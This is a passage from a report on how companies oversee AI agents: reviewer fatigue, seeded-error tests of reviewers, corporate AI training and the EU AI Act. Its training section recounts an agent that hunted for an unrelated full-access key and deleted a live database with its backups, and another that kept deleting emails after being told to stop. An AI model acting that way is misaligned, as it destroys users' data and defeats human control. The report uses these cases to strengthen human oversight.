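People also miss things when no machine is suggesting an answer. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators overlooked signals on their screens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps. At irregular intervals it made a double step, which they had to report. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The rate then rose only slightly, to 28% in the last half hour of the two-hour session.

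People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even in a short task. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in artificial images of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This is probably part of why Anthropic's testers did so much worse than Yan's participants.

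These problems call for different remedies. Automation bias can affect even a rested reviewer, who may still need to form an independent judgment. Breaks and shorter shifts help with fading vigilance. The direct remedy for habituation is to send fewer harmless requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. In its model, more requests can lead to worse outcomes because each one uses some of the reviewer's attention. That result comes from a simulation of tired reviewers, not a study of real ones.

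Sometimes more attention from the reviewer wouldn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents working with users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do to the files. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing which files it will change. Before blaming a reviewer for missing an error, a company should check whether the screen showed enough information to find it.

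### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that a company plants among an agent's outputs, in a way that does no harm, to measure how often reviewers catch it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points to two established versions in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens of airport staff, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiner knows but the laboratory does not.

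Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the staff at AI companies who review what automated monitors flag. Anthropic's August study doesn't qualify because it tested approval prompts in an artificial setting. Most companies can get a useful figure only by running their own test.

#### Choose realistic errors

The errors should resemble the ones the agent makes or could plausibly make. Good sources include past incidents, complaints, and mistakes that specialists found during the agent's trial period.

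Errors invented for a test are often too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes testing AI systems with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the systems found nearly all of them. Better errors required deleting text as well as changing it, so that a reviewer had to notice that something important was missing. The same lesson applies equally to tests of people. In accounts, a payment of €100,800 instead of €10,080 is easy to spot. A more realistic error is a payment that doesn't reflect an amendment in the contract folder.

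*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for checking AI judgments that also works for testing reviewers. A specialist independently establishes the right answer and keeps a verified version. The specialist then introduces one known error, so that a reviewer has only one good reason to refuse the request. Someone who did not design the error should confirm that a reviewer could find it with the documents and time available.

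The test should include some unusual requests that are correct. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing every unusual request, and the company wouldn't learn how often its reviewers block correct ones.

#### Place them safely

A seeded payment must not be able to move money. In the filter example, the company would copy an old case, give it a hidden test number and show it on the normal approval screen. The payment system would block any payment with that number, whatever the reviewer decided. Before the first test, somebody should approve a seeded request and confirm that no money leaves the account, the supplier gets no email and the ledger doesn't change.

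One person outside the review team should keep the list of tests and be able to stop them. Soon after reviewers decide on a test case, they need to be told it was a test, because otherwise a careful clerk may phone the supplier about it. The company should also remove the test cases from its accounts and from any data it uses to improve the agent.

Reviewers should know that they will be tested, but not when. Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing reviewers with deliberately planted errors, but warn that monitoring them is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may later use the data to judge individual performance. Before collecting any results, the company should decide who can see them.

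#### Measure the catch rate

Suppose the company's two reviewers handle 200 requests a day. Two seeded errors a day add about six minutes to each day's review time and give 40 tests over 20 working days. If the reviewers catch 30 of the 40, their catch rate is 75%.

Forty tests leave a good deal of uncertainty. One standard way to calculate the 95% interval is the Wilson method, which Anthropic also used for its interruption rates:

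(*d* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *d* is the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 seeded errors, the interval runs from roughly 60% to 86%.

| Errors caught | Observed catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 41% to 93% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
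| 300 of 400 | 75% | 71% to 79% |

If five employees each see eight of the 40 errors, the company learns something about the team but almost nothing about any one employee. The formula also works only if the results are independent. If one of two reviewers misses nearly everything, the interval is too narrow.

Small tests are bad at detecting change. If the team catches 24 of 40 errors in the next quarter, its rate has fallen from 75% to 60%, but a difference of this size can easily happen by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, the company would need to seed about 150 errors each quarter.

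An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors were wrong totals and 20 were missed contract amendments. The reviewers could catch every wrong total but only half of the missed amendments and still score 75%. The company should report results for each type of error and give most weight to the types that could do the most harm.

#### Compare the result with real errors

A seeded test probably makes reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Seeding also makes errors more common, which helps people notice them, as in the luggage experiment. If 1% of the agent's requests are normally wrong, two seeded errors among 200 requests double the error rate.

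The company should therefore also look at real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording which of an AI system's outputs a person reviewed, which defects turned up later, how serious they were and how long they took to surface. Suppose reviewers stopped 18 wrong payments in a quarter, and audits and complaints later revealed 12 that they had approved. The catch rate for real errors was then at most 60% (18 of 30), and lower if some errors have not surfaced yet. A specialist can find some of those by rechecking a random sample of approved payments.

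#### Act on the result

A company can use the measured catch rate in the break-even rule. In the earlier example, one payment in 100 was wrong, a review cost €4 and reviewers caught half of the wrong payments, so approval was worth its cost for payments above €800. With a catch rate of 75%, the threshold falls to €4 ÷ (0.01 × 0.75), or about €533, so reviewing smaller payments becomes worthwhile. Across the interval from 60% to 86%, the threshold falls from about €667 to €465. Because the test probably overstates the catch rate, a limit near €667 is easier to defend than one near €465.

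When the catch rate is low, the pattern of misses suggests what to change. If reviewers mostly miss contract amendments, a program can compare every price with the current contract. If they miss more after an hour of reviewing, they need shorter sessions. If they miss errors of all kinds, they may have too many requests or too little time for each. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break takes little time, but one missed error is weak evidence that somebody needs retraining.

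The company should decide before the test what result would make it reduce the agent's authority, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad score afterwards. If reviewers catch only a quarter of the wrong payments and do no better in a second test after the changes, their approval should not be the main protection against large losses. A fixed payment limit or a ban would be more reliable.

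Rewarding individual reviewers for their test scores is likely to backfire, because they would learn to recognise the tests or refuse far more requests that are sound, just to be safe. Mitchell and colleagues refer to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target.

### Warning signs in ordinary logs

Between occasional seeded tests, managers can use daily logs to decide where to look for problems, though they can't calculate the catch rate from them. Most of the signs below have an innocent explanation that a manager should rule out first.

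| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Approval within seconds, without opening the documents | The request is routine, or the reviewer already knows the case |
| Complicated requests take no longer than simple ones | The complicated ones come with better summaries |
| Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same | The reviewer has become more skilled |
| Refusals become rarer over the months | The agent has improved |
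| The reviewer never asks for more information, even about large sums | The screen already shows everything necessary |
| Many approvals arrive together at the end of a shift | The reviewer read the requests earlier and decided on them together |
| Reviewers allow more and more types of action permanently | They have found actions that do not need a prompt |

The first sign is the easiest to check. If a decision depends on a four-page contract, nobody can have read it in five seconds.

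Long review times can also be misleading. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the median time from opening a code change to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers left fewer comments. Most of that time may have been spent waiting in a queue, but a manager who saw only the longer times might conclude that reviewers had become more thorough.

Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, and rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' work. But careful reviewers can produce long runs too. If a careful reviewer approves 97% of requests, the chance of 50 approvals in a row is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. A run of 50 is therefore enough reason to recheck a few of the decisions, but not to accuse anybody.

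*Beyond Lexical Metrics* offers little evidence that companies can detect habituation from the wording of reviewers' comments. The standard measures detected nothing, and a more complex model could recognise a reviewer's later comments only slightly better than a rule that labelled every comment as late.

Software that learns from approvals can make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a tired clerk approves an action 30 times without paying attention, the tool may stop asking and take that action without approval from then on. Before allowing this, the company should have someone else review a sample of the 30 approvals.

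Managers should be careful about turning any of these signs into a rule. If the company requires every review to last at least 30 seconds, some reviewers will wait 30 seconds before they click. A better response to a run of five-second approvals is to ask the reviewer what they looked at, recheck some of the cases and include that type of request in the next seeded test.

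## How companies organise staff training for work with agents

A company that tests its reviewers will probably find some who need training, but few of the large AI courses that employers have described publicly cover reviewing. Johnson & Johnson and Dell, for example, began with general courses on generative AI. Training in supervising agents came later, and companies have published much less about it.

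### Courses at Johnson & Johnson

By April 2024, about 20,000 of Johnson & Johnson's roughly 130,000 employees had taken a course on generative AI, which the company required before anyone could use the technology at work. Kell (2024), in *Johnson & Johnson CIO says employee upskilling is key*, also reported that employees had completed nearly 30,000 courses in the company's digital boot camp, which covers the basics of AI, automation, data and related subjects.

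Jim Swanson, Johnson & Johnson's chief information officer, wants employees to be "bilingual", meaning they know both their own field and the technology useful in it. A finance employee might learn to use forecasting models, for example. Swanson first tried the idea in his own department of around 4,000 people. In the MIT Career Development Office's *Q&A with Jim Swanson*, he divided the programme into education, experience and exposure. Education means courses and short videos. For experience, employees join temporary projects outside their usual jobs, and for exposure they find mentors on the company's learning platform, J&J Learn.

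The numbers grew over the next two years, though they don't all measure the same thing. An undated profile from the Swiss business school IMD mentions generative AI training for more than 56,000 employees and digital boot camps for another 14,000. In November 2025 Rowena Yeo, J&J's chief technology officer, said that roughly 89,000 employees had completed a course on AI fundamentals and that J&J offered master classes for different roles (Ang, 2025, *Companies need to take a human-centric approach to AI, experts say*).

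Fortune's updated article gives 89,000 as the number of J&J employees who completed the course, roughly two-thirds of the workforce, and no longer calls the course mandatory. The first version described a mandatory course for J&J's "roughly 80,000 global employees". That figure is still in circulation, but it can't be right because the company employs far more people.

Johnson & Johnson employees spent nearly 80,000 hours on nearly 120,000 pieces of AI-related training in 2025, or about 40 minutes per piece, according to the company's *2025 Health for Humanity Report*, published in June 2026. The average employee spent 34 hours on training of all kinds that year, which comes to about 4.4 million hours for a workforce of 130,000, so AI accounted for roughly 2% of the total. Forty minutes is long enough to explain what a language model is and which data employees should not paste into one,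 but it leaves little time to practise finding an outdated price in an agent's payment request.

Courses are only part of J&J's programme. Ajay Anand, whose unit provides business services to the rest of the company, told CDO Magazine in January 2026 that the unit picks "change champions" early to promote new ways of working and guide their colleagues. It also uses short surveys and one-on-one meetings to find out how employees are coping, so that it can adjust its support. J&J's chief learning officer described experiments with AI tutors that comment on how an employee answers questions, but told CDO Magazine that the technology was not yet good enough.

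In the summer of 2026, Johnson & Johnson's medicines business was advertising for a *Director, AI Literacy* to turn such champions into a formal network. The director would select employees as AI ambassadors, train them and support them as they teach others. The ambassadors are supposed to promote responsible use and also speed up adoption. Those aims can conflict, because an ambassador whose success depends on how many colleagues use a tool has little reason to teach them when to reject its suggestions.

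None of these accounts mentions training staff to supervise agents, although J&J was hiring a manager to build approvals into its cloud agents at about the same time. Individual teams may well teach supervision. J&J says its company-wide programme aims to give everyone a basic understanding of AI and then help them apply it in their own roles.

### How J&J measures skills

J&J also tried to find out what its employees could already do. *Resolving Workforce Skills Gaps with AI-Powered Insights* (Van der Meulen, Tona and Leidner, 2024), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, uses the company as a case study of "skills inference", or estimating people's skills from records their employer already holds.

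Eastwood describes the procedure in *How companies can use AI to find and close skills gaps*. J&J began it in 2020 with its 4,000 technologists and extended it to other units a year later. The company first chose 41 skills that it expected to need in five to ten years, such as managing its core data and automating routine software tasks, and grouped them into 11 capabilities. It then selected four sources of evidence: its personnel system, recruiting database, record of courses taken and project management tool. A language model used this evidence to rate each technologist on each skill from 0 to 5.

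Employees rated themselves on the same scale, and J&J considered the model's score usable if it was less than one point from the employee's own. For example, if the model gave someone 2.4 for a skill, the score was usable if that person chose 3.1 but not if they chose 4.

This check catches some mistakes, such as a record that omits what someone learned in an earlier job. But the two ratings can agree and both be wrong, since an employee who has taken many courses may get a high rating from the model and feel confident without being able to do the work. The method is better at finding broad gaps, such as a region with few data scientists, than at certifying a particular person's skills.

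J&J let employees opt out and barred managers from using the ratings in performance reviews. For workforce planning, the company removed names and looked only at totals. The University of Gothenburg's *AI for mapping employee skills* adds that J&J consulted workers' representatives and let employees and managers correct the inferred ratings. MIT researcher Nick van der Meulen believes the promise to keep ratings out of reviews made people more honest about their weaknesses.

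The reported effects are encouraging, but they do not include improvements in employees' work. Use of J&J's professional development resources rose 20% after the first round of ratings, and by March 2024, 90% of technologists had opened the learning platform. The researchers also associate the system with more internal job moves, a better match between employees and digital roles, and fewer resignations from those roles. J&J was making many other changes at the time, so the system may not have caused all of these effects.

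J&J later found other uses for its skills data. SHRM's case study *How J&J Uses Transparency and Career Mapping to Upskill Employees*, first published in 2024, reports that J&J recognised about 5,000 skills and attached 20 to 30 of them to every job. The company had started using the data to help managers choose which skills to test in job interviews, and was bringing it into workforce planning. Christina Norris-Watts, who was in charge of assessment, said the company did not trust the data enough to base employment decisions on it. That caution is sensible, but it depends on the quality of the data, which could improve. A company that promises to use skills ratings only for training should put the promise in writing before the ratings become good enough that managers want to use them for other purposes.

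J&J chose its 41 skills before companies had agents built on language models. To measure how well people review an agent's work, a company would need evidence other than course records, such as how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The right to opt out would also have to change. An employee can reasonably decline to have a computer guess their skills for career planning, but someone who refuses any test of their reviewing shouldn't be the only person approving large payments.

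### Programmes at other large employers

After reorganising some of its senior staff in mid-2023, Dell developed a core AI curriculum and asked all employees to enrol in a course on fundamentals, according to Fortune (2024). The course covers safe and responsible use of generative AI and how it can improve the way people work. Further courses range from introductions for non-technical staff to advanced material for data scientists.

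In 2025, Citigroup required about 175,000 employees to take a course on writing prompts, the instructions people give to a language model. The course adapts to what each employee already knows. The bank expected experienced users to finish in under ten minutes and beginners in about half an hour.

Walmart announced in September 2025 that it would offer its American shop and office staff a free AI certification developed with OpenAI. Because the certification is optional, the staff who need it most may not take it.

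The auditing and consulting firm PwC has described training that is closer to what a reviewer needs. Jenn Kosar, who leads its AI assurance work in the United States, told Business Insider in August 2025 that new auditors would become reviewers and supervisors almost as soon as they joined, because AI would do much of the routine work that used to occupy their first years. PwC was therefore giving critical thinking and professional scepticism more weight in their training.

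| Employer | Who gets the training | Time | Compulsory | Required for access to AI tools | Covers supervising AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J&J | All staff, with further courses by role | About 40 minutes per AI course | The generative AI course, for its users | Yes, in 2024 | Not mentioned |
| Dell | All staff, with further courses by role | Not stated | Staff "asked to enroll" | Not stated | Not mentioned |
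| Citigroup | About 175,000 employees | 10 to 30 minutes | Yes | No, staff already had the tools | No, the subject is prompts |
| Walmart | US staff | Not stated | No | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| PwC | New auditors in the US | Part of their early training | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

All these descriptions come from the employers, who have more reason to publish the number of people trained than the content of the lessons. Still, the pattern is plausible. A company can give 175,000 people a half-hour course on prompts because the same course is useful to nearly all of them. A course on reviewing has to cover specific work, such as an audit or a supplier's invoice, so it reaches fewer people and costs more to prepare.

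### How many firms make oversight training a priority

In July 2025 Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, the magazine's commercial research arm, surveyed 603 business and technology leaders around the world. It found that 44% of organisations were prioritising training in overseeing agents and 39% were concentrating on guardrails and governance for AI (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*).

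The 44% of organisations that called training a priority had not necessarily trained their employees yet. Only 9% of the organisations had fully deployed agents, while half were running pilots or exploring possible uses, so many of the 44% were probably preparing for work that had barely started. Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software, paid for the research, and both benefit if companies think they should prepare for agents.

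No later survey appears to have repeated the question. The 44% may be out of date, because McKinsey's 2026 survey found more large companies scaling agents than a year earlier. It is unclear from the old figure whether companies have expanded training to keep pace or whether more employees now supervise agents without any preparation.

### The duty to support AI literacy in the EU

Companies in the EU also have a legal reason to train staff. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has required providers and deployers of AI systems to take steps to develop their employees' AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. The duty covers AI systems in general, including the many that the Act does not class as high-risk.

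The EU AI Act originally required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this obligation with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament and the member states weakened the obligation but kept it, and the amended article entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

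Companies must still take measures to help their employees and others who act on their behalf develop AI literacy. They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). The measures should take account of each person's role, previous training and the setting in which they use the system.

The law doesn't prescribe a particular course. *Artículo 4 del Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial* (Muñoz-Gallego, 2026) reports the Commission's clarification that no course or certificate guarantees compliance on its own. A company should still keep records. *El AI Act te exige formar en IA desde febrero* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says that national authorities have been able to ask for evidence since 2 August 2026, and that emailing staff a PDF would not be very convincing evidence.

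Suppose the manufacturer in the filter dispute is based in Germany. Its accounts agent is not high-risk, so the Act's oversight duties would not apply, but Article 4 would. If the manufacturer gave the clerk who approves the agent's payments a general course on prompts, it could probably show that it had taken some measure. But it would have trouble explaining how the course took account of the clerk's role, which may never involve writing a prompt.

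A company can therefore comply with Article 4 without knowing whether any of its reviewers can spot a wrong payment. The law sets a minimum for the training programme, and the company still has to decide what kind would help.

### Choices in setting up a programme

#### Everyone or reviewers first

The case for training everyone is that a company often doesn't know who will work with an agent. An employee may start one from an ordinary office program, or receive a colleague's report without knowing that an agent wrote it. General training also gives employees a shared vocabulary and makes it easier to tell them what the company forbids.

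The argument for training reviewers first is that their mistakes do the most damage. Suppose 500 of a company's 50,000 employees approve agents' actions. A 40-minute course for everyone would take about 33,000 working hours, while two six-hour days of practice for the reviewers would take 6,000, less than a fifth as much.

The extra training time for reviewers could pay for itself quickly. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 requests a day, one of them is wrong, and missing it costs €400 on average. If training raised the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 75%, it would save an average of €100 a day. Twelve hours of training at €50 an hour costs €600, which the company would recover in six working days. If the training had no effect, the €600 would be wasted, so it makes sense to try it with a small group first and measure their catch rate before and after.

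A company that already uses agents should first train the reviewers, their deputies and the managers who decide what the agents may do. A short course for everyone else can follow. Connie Zheng, an academic at the University of South Australia quoted by Ang, warns that introducing AI carelessly across a whole organisation can cause stress, which is another reason not to put every employee through the same programme at once.

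#### Central courses or practice in teams

A central course teaches everyone the same rules, costs little per person and leaves a record that the company can show to a regulator. But it can't easily include the details a review depends on. For example, a clerk needs to know where the manufacturer keeps contract amendments, and a chemist needs to know which solubility figures look suspicious.

People learn such details more easily from colleagues and real cases. Van der Meulen told Eastwood that employees need mentors and practical work in addition to online modules. The accounts team could spend an afternoon reviewing 20 old disputes, including some the agent got wrong, and compare what each person would have approved.

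Companies can also learn from trials what a standard course is unlikely to teach. Standard Chartered, a British bank, tested generative AI internally for drafting staff appraisals before letting supervisors use it. Will Brown, its head of human resources, said the trial led to open conversations about how employees felt when their bosses used AI to write about them.

Ambassador networks like the one J&J is planning combine the two approaches. If a company trains 100 ambassadors and each one teaches 50 colleagues, it reaches 5,000 people without hiring 100 full-time instructors. But ambassadors also pass on their mistakes. If one believes that the agent's summary is enough to judge a payment, 50 colleagues may learn to skip reading the contract. The central team should therefore write the training cases and the correct answers, and let the ambassadors adapt the rest.

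#### Before or after access

Requiring employees to take a course before using generative AI, as J&J did, ensures that nobody starts without basic instruction and gives people who want the tool a reason to finish the course. But it also delays access, and employees who can't get the company's tool may use a public one, where the company has no control over the data. They may also forget much of the course if they take it weeks before they can practise.

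Citigroup trained staff who already had the tools, so they could try out what they learned the same day. But some may already have had months to form bad habits.

A company can separate the right to use an agent from the right to approve its actions. An employee would need only a short introduction before asking an agent to look up delivery records, because a mistake there does little harm. The payment system, however, would accept approvals only from people who had completed the reviewer training. The company would need to train enough deputies. Otherwise, one reviewer's illness could stop all payments above the approval limit, and a manager would be tempted to switch off the training requirement.

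#### Completion or demonstrated skill

Most companies count course completions. Swanson told the MIT Career Development Office that J&J tracks how many people take part, which courses they choose and how long they spend on them, and that this encourages departments to compete with each other. Such tracking takes little effort and suits a company that wants to know whether its message has reached people. But competition over completions favours short, easy courses, and the total can rise because the same people take more of them. J&J's 120,000 completions in 2025 could come from 120,000 employees or from 40,000 who each took three courses.

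A test of skill takes more work, but it can be fairly short. For example, a trainee reviewer might get ten realistic cases with one error each, mixed with cases that have no errors, and have to find at least eight of the errors.

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 75% | 53% |
| 90% | 93% |

The test separates weak reviewers from strong ones quite well, but for someone in the middle the result is little better than chance. The figures hold if the cases are independent and equally hard. A trainee who narrowly fails should therefore get practice and a second test with new cases, not a permanent mark in their file. Passing shows only what a reviewer can do when paying attention, so the company still needs to plant deliberate errors in everyday work to see whether that attention lasts.

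For general courses, completion is a reasonable measure, because the company mainly wants people to know the rules. Employees should have to demonstrate the relevant skill before they can release money or submit a document to a regulator. Gastón Carrión of the consulting firm Accenture suggested, at an event the firm sponsored, that companies spend three dollars on people for every dollar they spend on technology. Accenture sells help with both, and a company that follows this ratio still needs to know which employees can do the job.

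## What staff need to learn, and whether training works

A company has to decide which skills its employees need before it can test them. Someone who works with an agent needs seven, listed here in the order a task calls for them.

### Seven skills for working with an agent

#### Choosing what to delegate

Employees need to know which kinds of case the agent gets wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for deciding which of a language model's weaknesses are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within a group of cases. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in that group divided by the number of right ones.

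*Exercise.* An agent has settled 1,000 disputes and got 50 wrong. Eighty of the disputes involved an amended contract, and the agent got 30 of those wrong. Which disputes should staff handle themselves?

The answer is the 80 disputes with amendments. Their coverage is 60% (30 of 50 errors) and their error ratio is 0.6 (30 wrong, 50 right). In the other 920 disputes, the agent made 20 mistakes, or about 2%.

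What staff need to learn can change with the model. On one set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found one group of problems worth teaching people about for GPT-4o, but five for the older GPT-3.5. A company therefore has to update this lesson when it changes its agent's model.

#### Writing the task

A task given to an agent needs a goal, limits and a way to check that it is done. "Settle this dispute and close the case" is a poor instruction, because the agent can close the case after paying the wrong sum. A better instruction tells the agent to pay for the units the warehouse counted, at the contract price in force on the delivery date, and to ask if the documents disagree. The task is done when the payment equals the count multiplied by the price, which anyone can check.

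#### Judging a plan

A reviewer should write down what a plan assumes before approving it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of making people think about an AI's plan for a writing task. People who examined the plan's assumptions overlooked errors least often, and people who asked "what if" questions overlooked them most often. This difference was small, and it was the only reliable one between any two groups. In the dispute over the air filters, the agent's plan assumed that the purchase order contained the current price. A clerk who had written down that assumption would have known to check whether the price was current.

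#### Noticing trouble during the run

Signs of trouble include repeated failures, a change of method, and the use of files or logins unrelated to the task.

*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an incident that can be used as a training exercise. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which runs a software platform for car rental firms, was doing a routine job in a test environment when its credentials did not match. The agent decided to delete a storage volume, searched an unrelated file for an access key, found one with full access and used it. This deleted the live database and its backups. In the exercise, trainees see these steps one at a time and decide when they should stop the agent and whether a person could have done so.

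The correct answer is to stop the agent when it decides to delete storage, because mismatched credentials are no reason to delete data. In practice, nobody could have stopped it, even though the founder was watching, because the whole incident took nine seconds. Trainees who answer "watch more closely" are therefore wrong. The company needed a key with narrower access and a block on deletion.

#### Checking the result against independent evidence

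Evidence is independent if it doesn't come from the agent or from someone who benefits from the result. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people AI answers, 70% of them correct, along with a source document, retrieved passages or support written by a language model. Working from the full document took more effort, but people given the model-written support tended to accept more answers and trust them more.

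*Exercise.* An agent proposes to pay for 600 labels and cites three documents that confirm the quantity: the supplier's bill, delivery note and email. How many independent confirmations does the agent have?

The answer is none, because all three come from the company that wants the money. The trainee should open the warehouse's own count, which is 560 in this exercise.

What a company calls its agent may also affect how carefully people check its work. Aquino cites a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor in which managers reviewed documents less carefully when they believed an "AI employee" had produced them.

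#### Stopping the agent

Typing "stop" may not halt an agent; one researcher's agent kept deleting emails after being told to stop. Reviewers should practise suspending the agent's login in a test system, then checking which actions it had already completed. They also need to know that nobody will blame them for a false alarm.

#### Reporting failures

A useful report describes the task, what the agent did, how someone noticed the problem and which effects remain. Staff also need to know where to send it. Aquino describes an agent that explains parental leave, calculates whether an employee is eligible and files the request. If it makes a mistake, HR, IT, compliance or whoever owns the process could be responsible. James Cook, a senior partner at IBM, which sells agent software, told Aquino that the company needs to make clear who is responsible.

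### A half-day course for one department

This sample course is for eight people in accounts who approve an agent's payments. All the cases come from their own work.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 25 | Go through three of the agent's past failures and find the document that would have exposed each one |
| 30 | Sort ten disputes into those to delegate and those to keep, and rewrite two vague instructions |
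| 30 | List the assumptions in four plans, one of which should not go ahead |
| 10 | Break |
| 40 | Calculate the sum owed in six disputes before seeing the agent's figure, then compare |
| 20 | Suspend an agent in a test system, list what it had completed and write a report |
| 10 | Break |
| 60 | Practical test |
| 15 | Go through every missed error and every wrong refusal |

The test has 20 payment requests, ten of which contain one error each. Reviewers work alone on the normal approval screen and get three minutes per request. To pass, they must find at least eight errors and refuse no more than one correct request.

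After four months, the reviewers take a second test with new cases and without studying beforehand, because the company wants to know what they can do on an ordinary day. Eight people looking for ten errors each give 80 results per test, enough to notice a large fall in the team's score. The company should repeat the test sooner if it changes the agent's model. Between tests, it can plant errors in everyday work.

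### How oversight can wear down the overseer

Staff may lose the skills they learn in training if their job gives them little chance to use them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operators get little practice but have to step in at the most difficult moments, and after years of monitoring, even experienced operators may have lost their skill. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, because people rarely need to step in.

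In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues applied this argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer" in their paper contrasting agents with chatbots.

They argue that an employee who hands a task to an agent gets less practice at looking for evidence and comparing explanations, so those abilities weaken. The employee also loses track of the state of the work, because they now read about it instead of doing it. When something unusual happens, they have to switch from routine approval to careful analysis, which is hard to do in the middle of a task. Developers may make the problem worse if they treat approvals as a sign of success when training the agent, because tired reviewers would then teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

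The claim about training is a prediction. Much of the evidence for the rest comes from research on older automation, on people writing or coding with AI, and from users' own accounts. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. Authorising actions is harder, but that doesn't prove people can't learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better screens and logs will help, but point out that no screen can remove the fatigue of a long session.

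They recommend several things employers can do:

- **Teach people to recognise fatigue.** A clerk who can't remember what was in the last contract should stop reviewing for a while.
- **Rotate people** between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without the agent. Enforced breaks and shorter shifts serve the same purpose.
- **Have people regularly do the work without the agent.** Bainbridge made a similar suggestion, that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator.

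Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures. Breaks and rotation look more dependable than recognising fatigue, because they work even if reviewers don't notice they are tired. Unaided work takes fairly little time. If each reviewer settles two disputes a week by hand, at 30 minutes each, they spend one hour out of 30 hours of reviewing, or about 3%. The company should choose the disputes at random, or reviewers will pick the easy ones.

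### Studies of skill loss and weaker learning

#### Losing a skill

The most direct evidence that people lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skills by working with AI. It cautions that the study was not randomised, so a different mix of patients or the season could explain the fall.

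A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
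|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once results were adjusted for differences between patients. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The two studies together don't settle whether doctors lose this skill.

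#### Failing to gain one

The evidence that people learn less with AI is stronger, because several of these studies assigned people at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers completed two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the code. That half later scored 4.15 points lower than the others on a 27-point quiz taken without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, a skill reviewers need. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

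Quiz scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. The four who delegated everything to it averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask questions.

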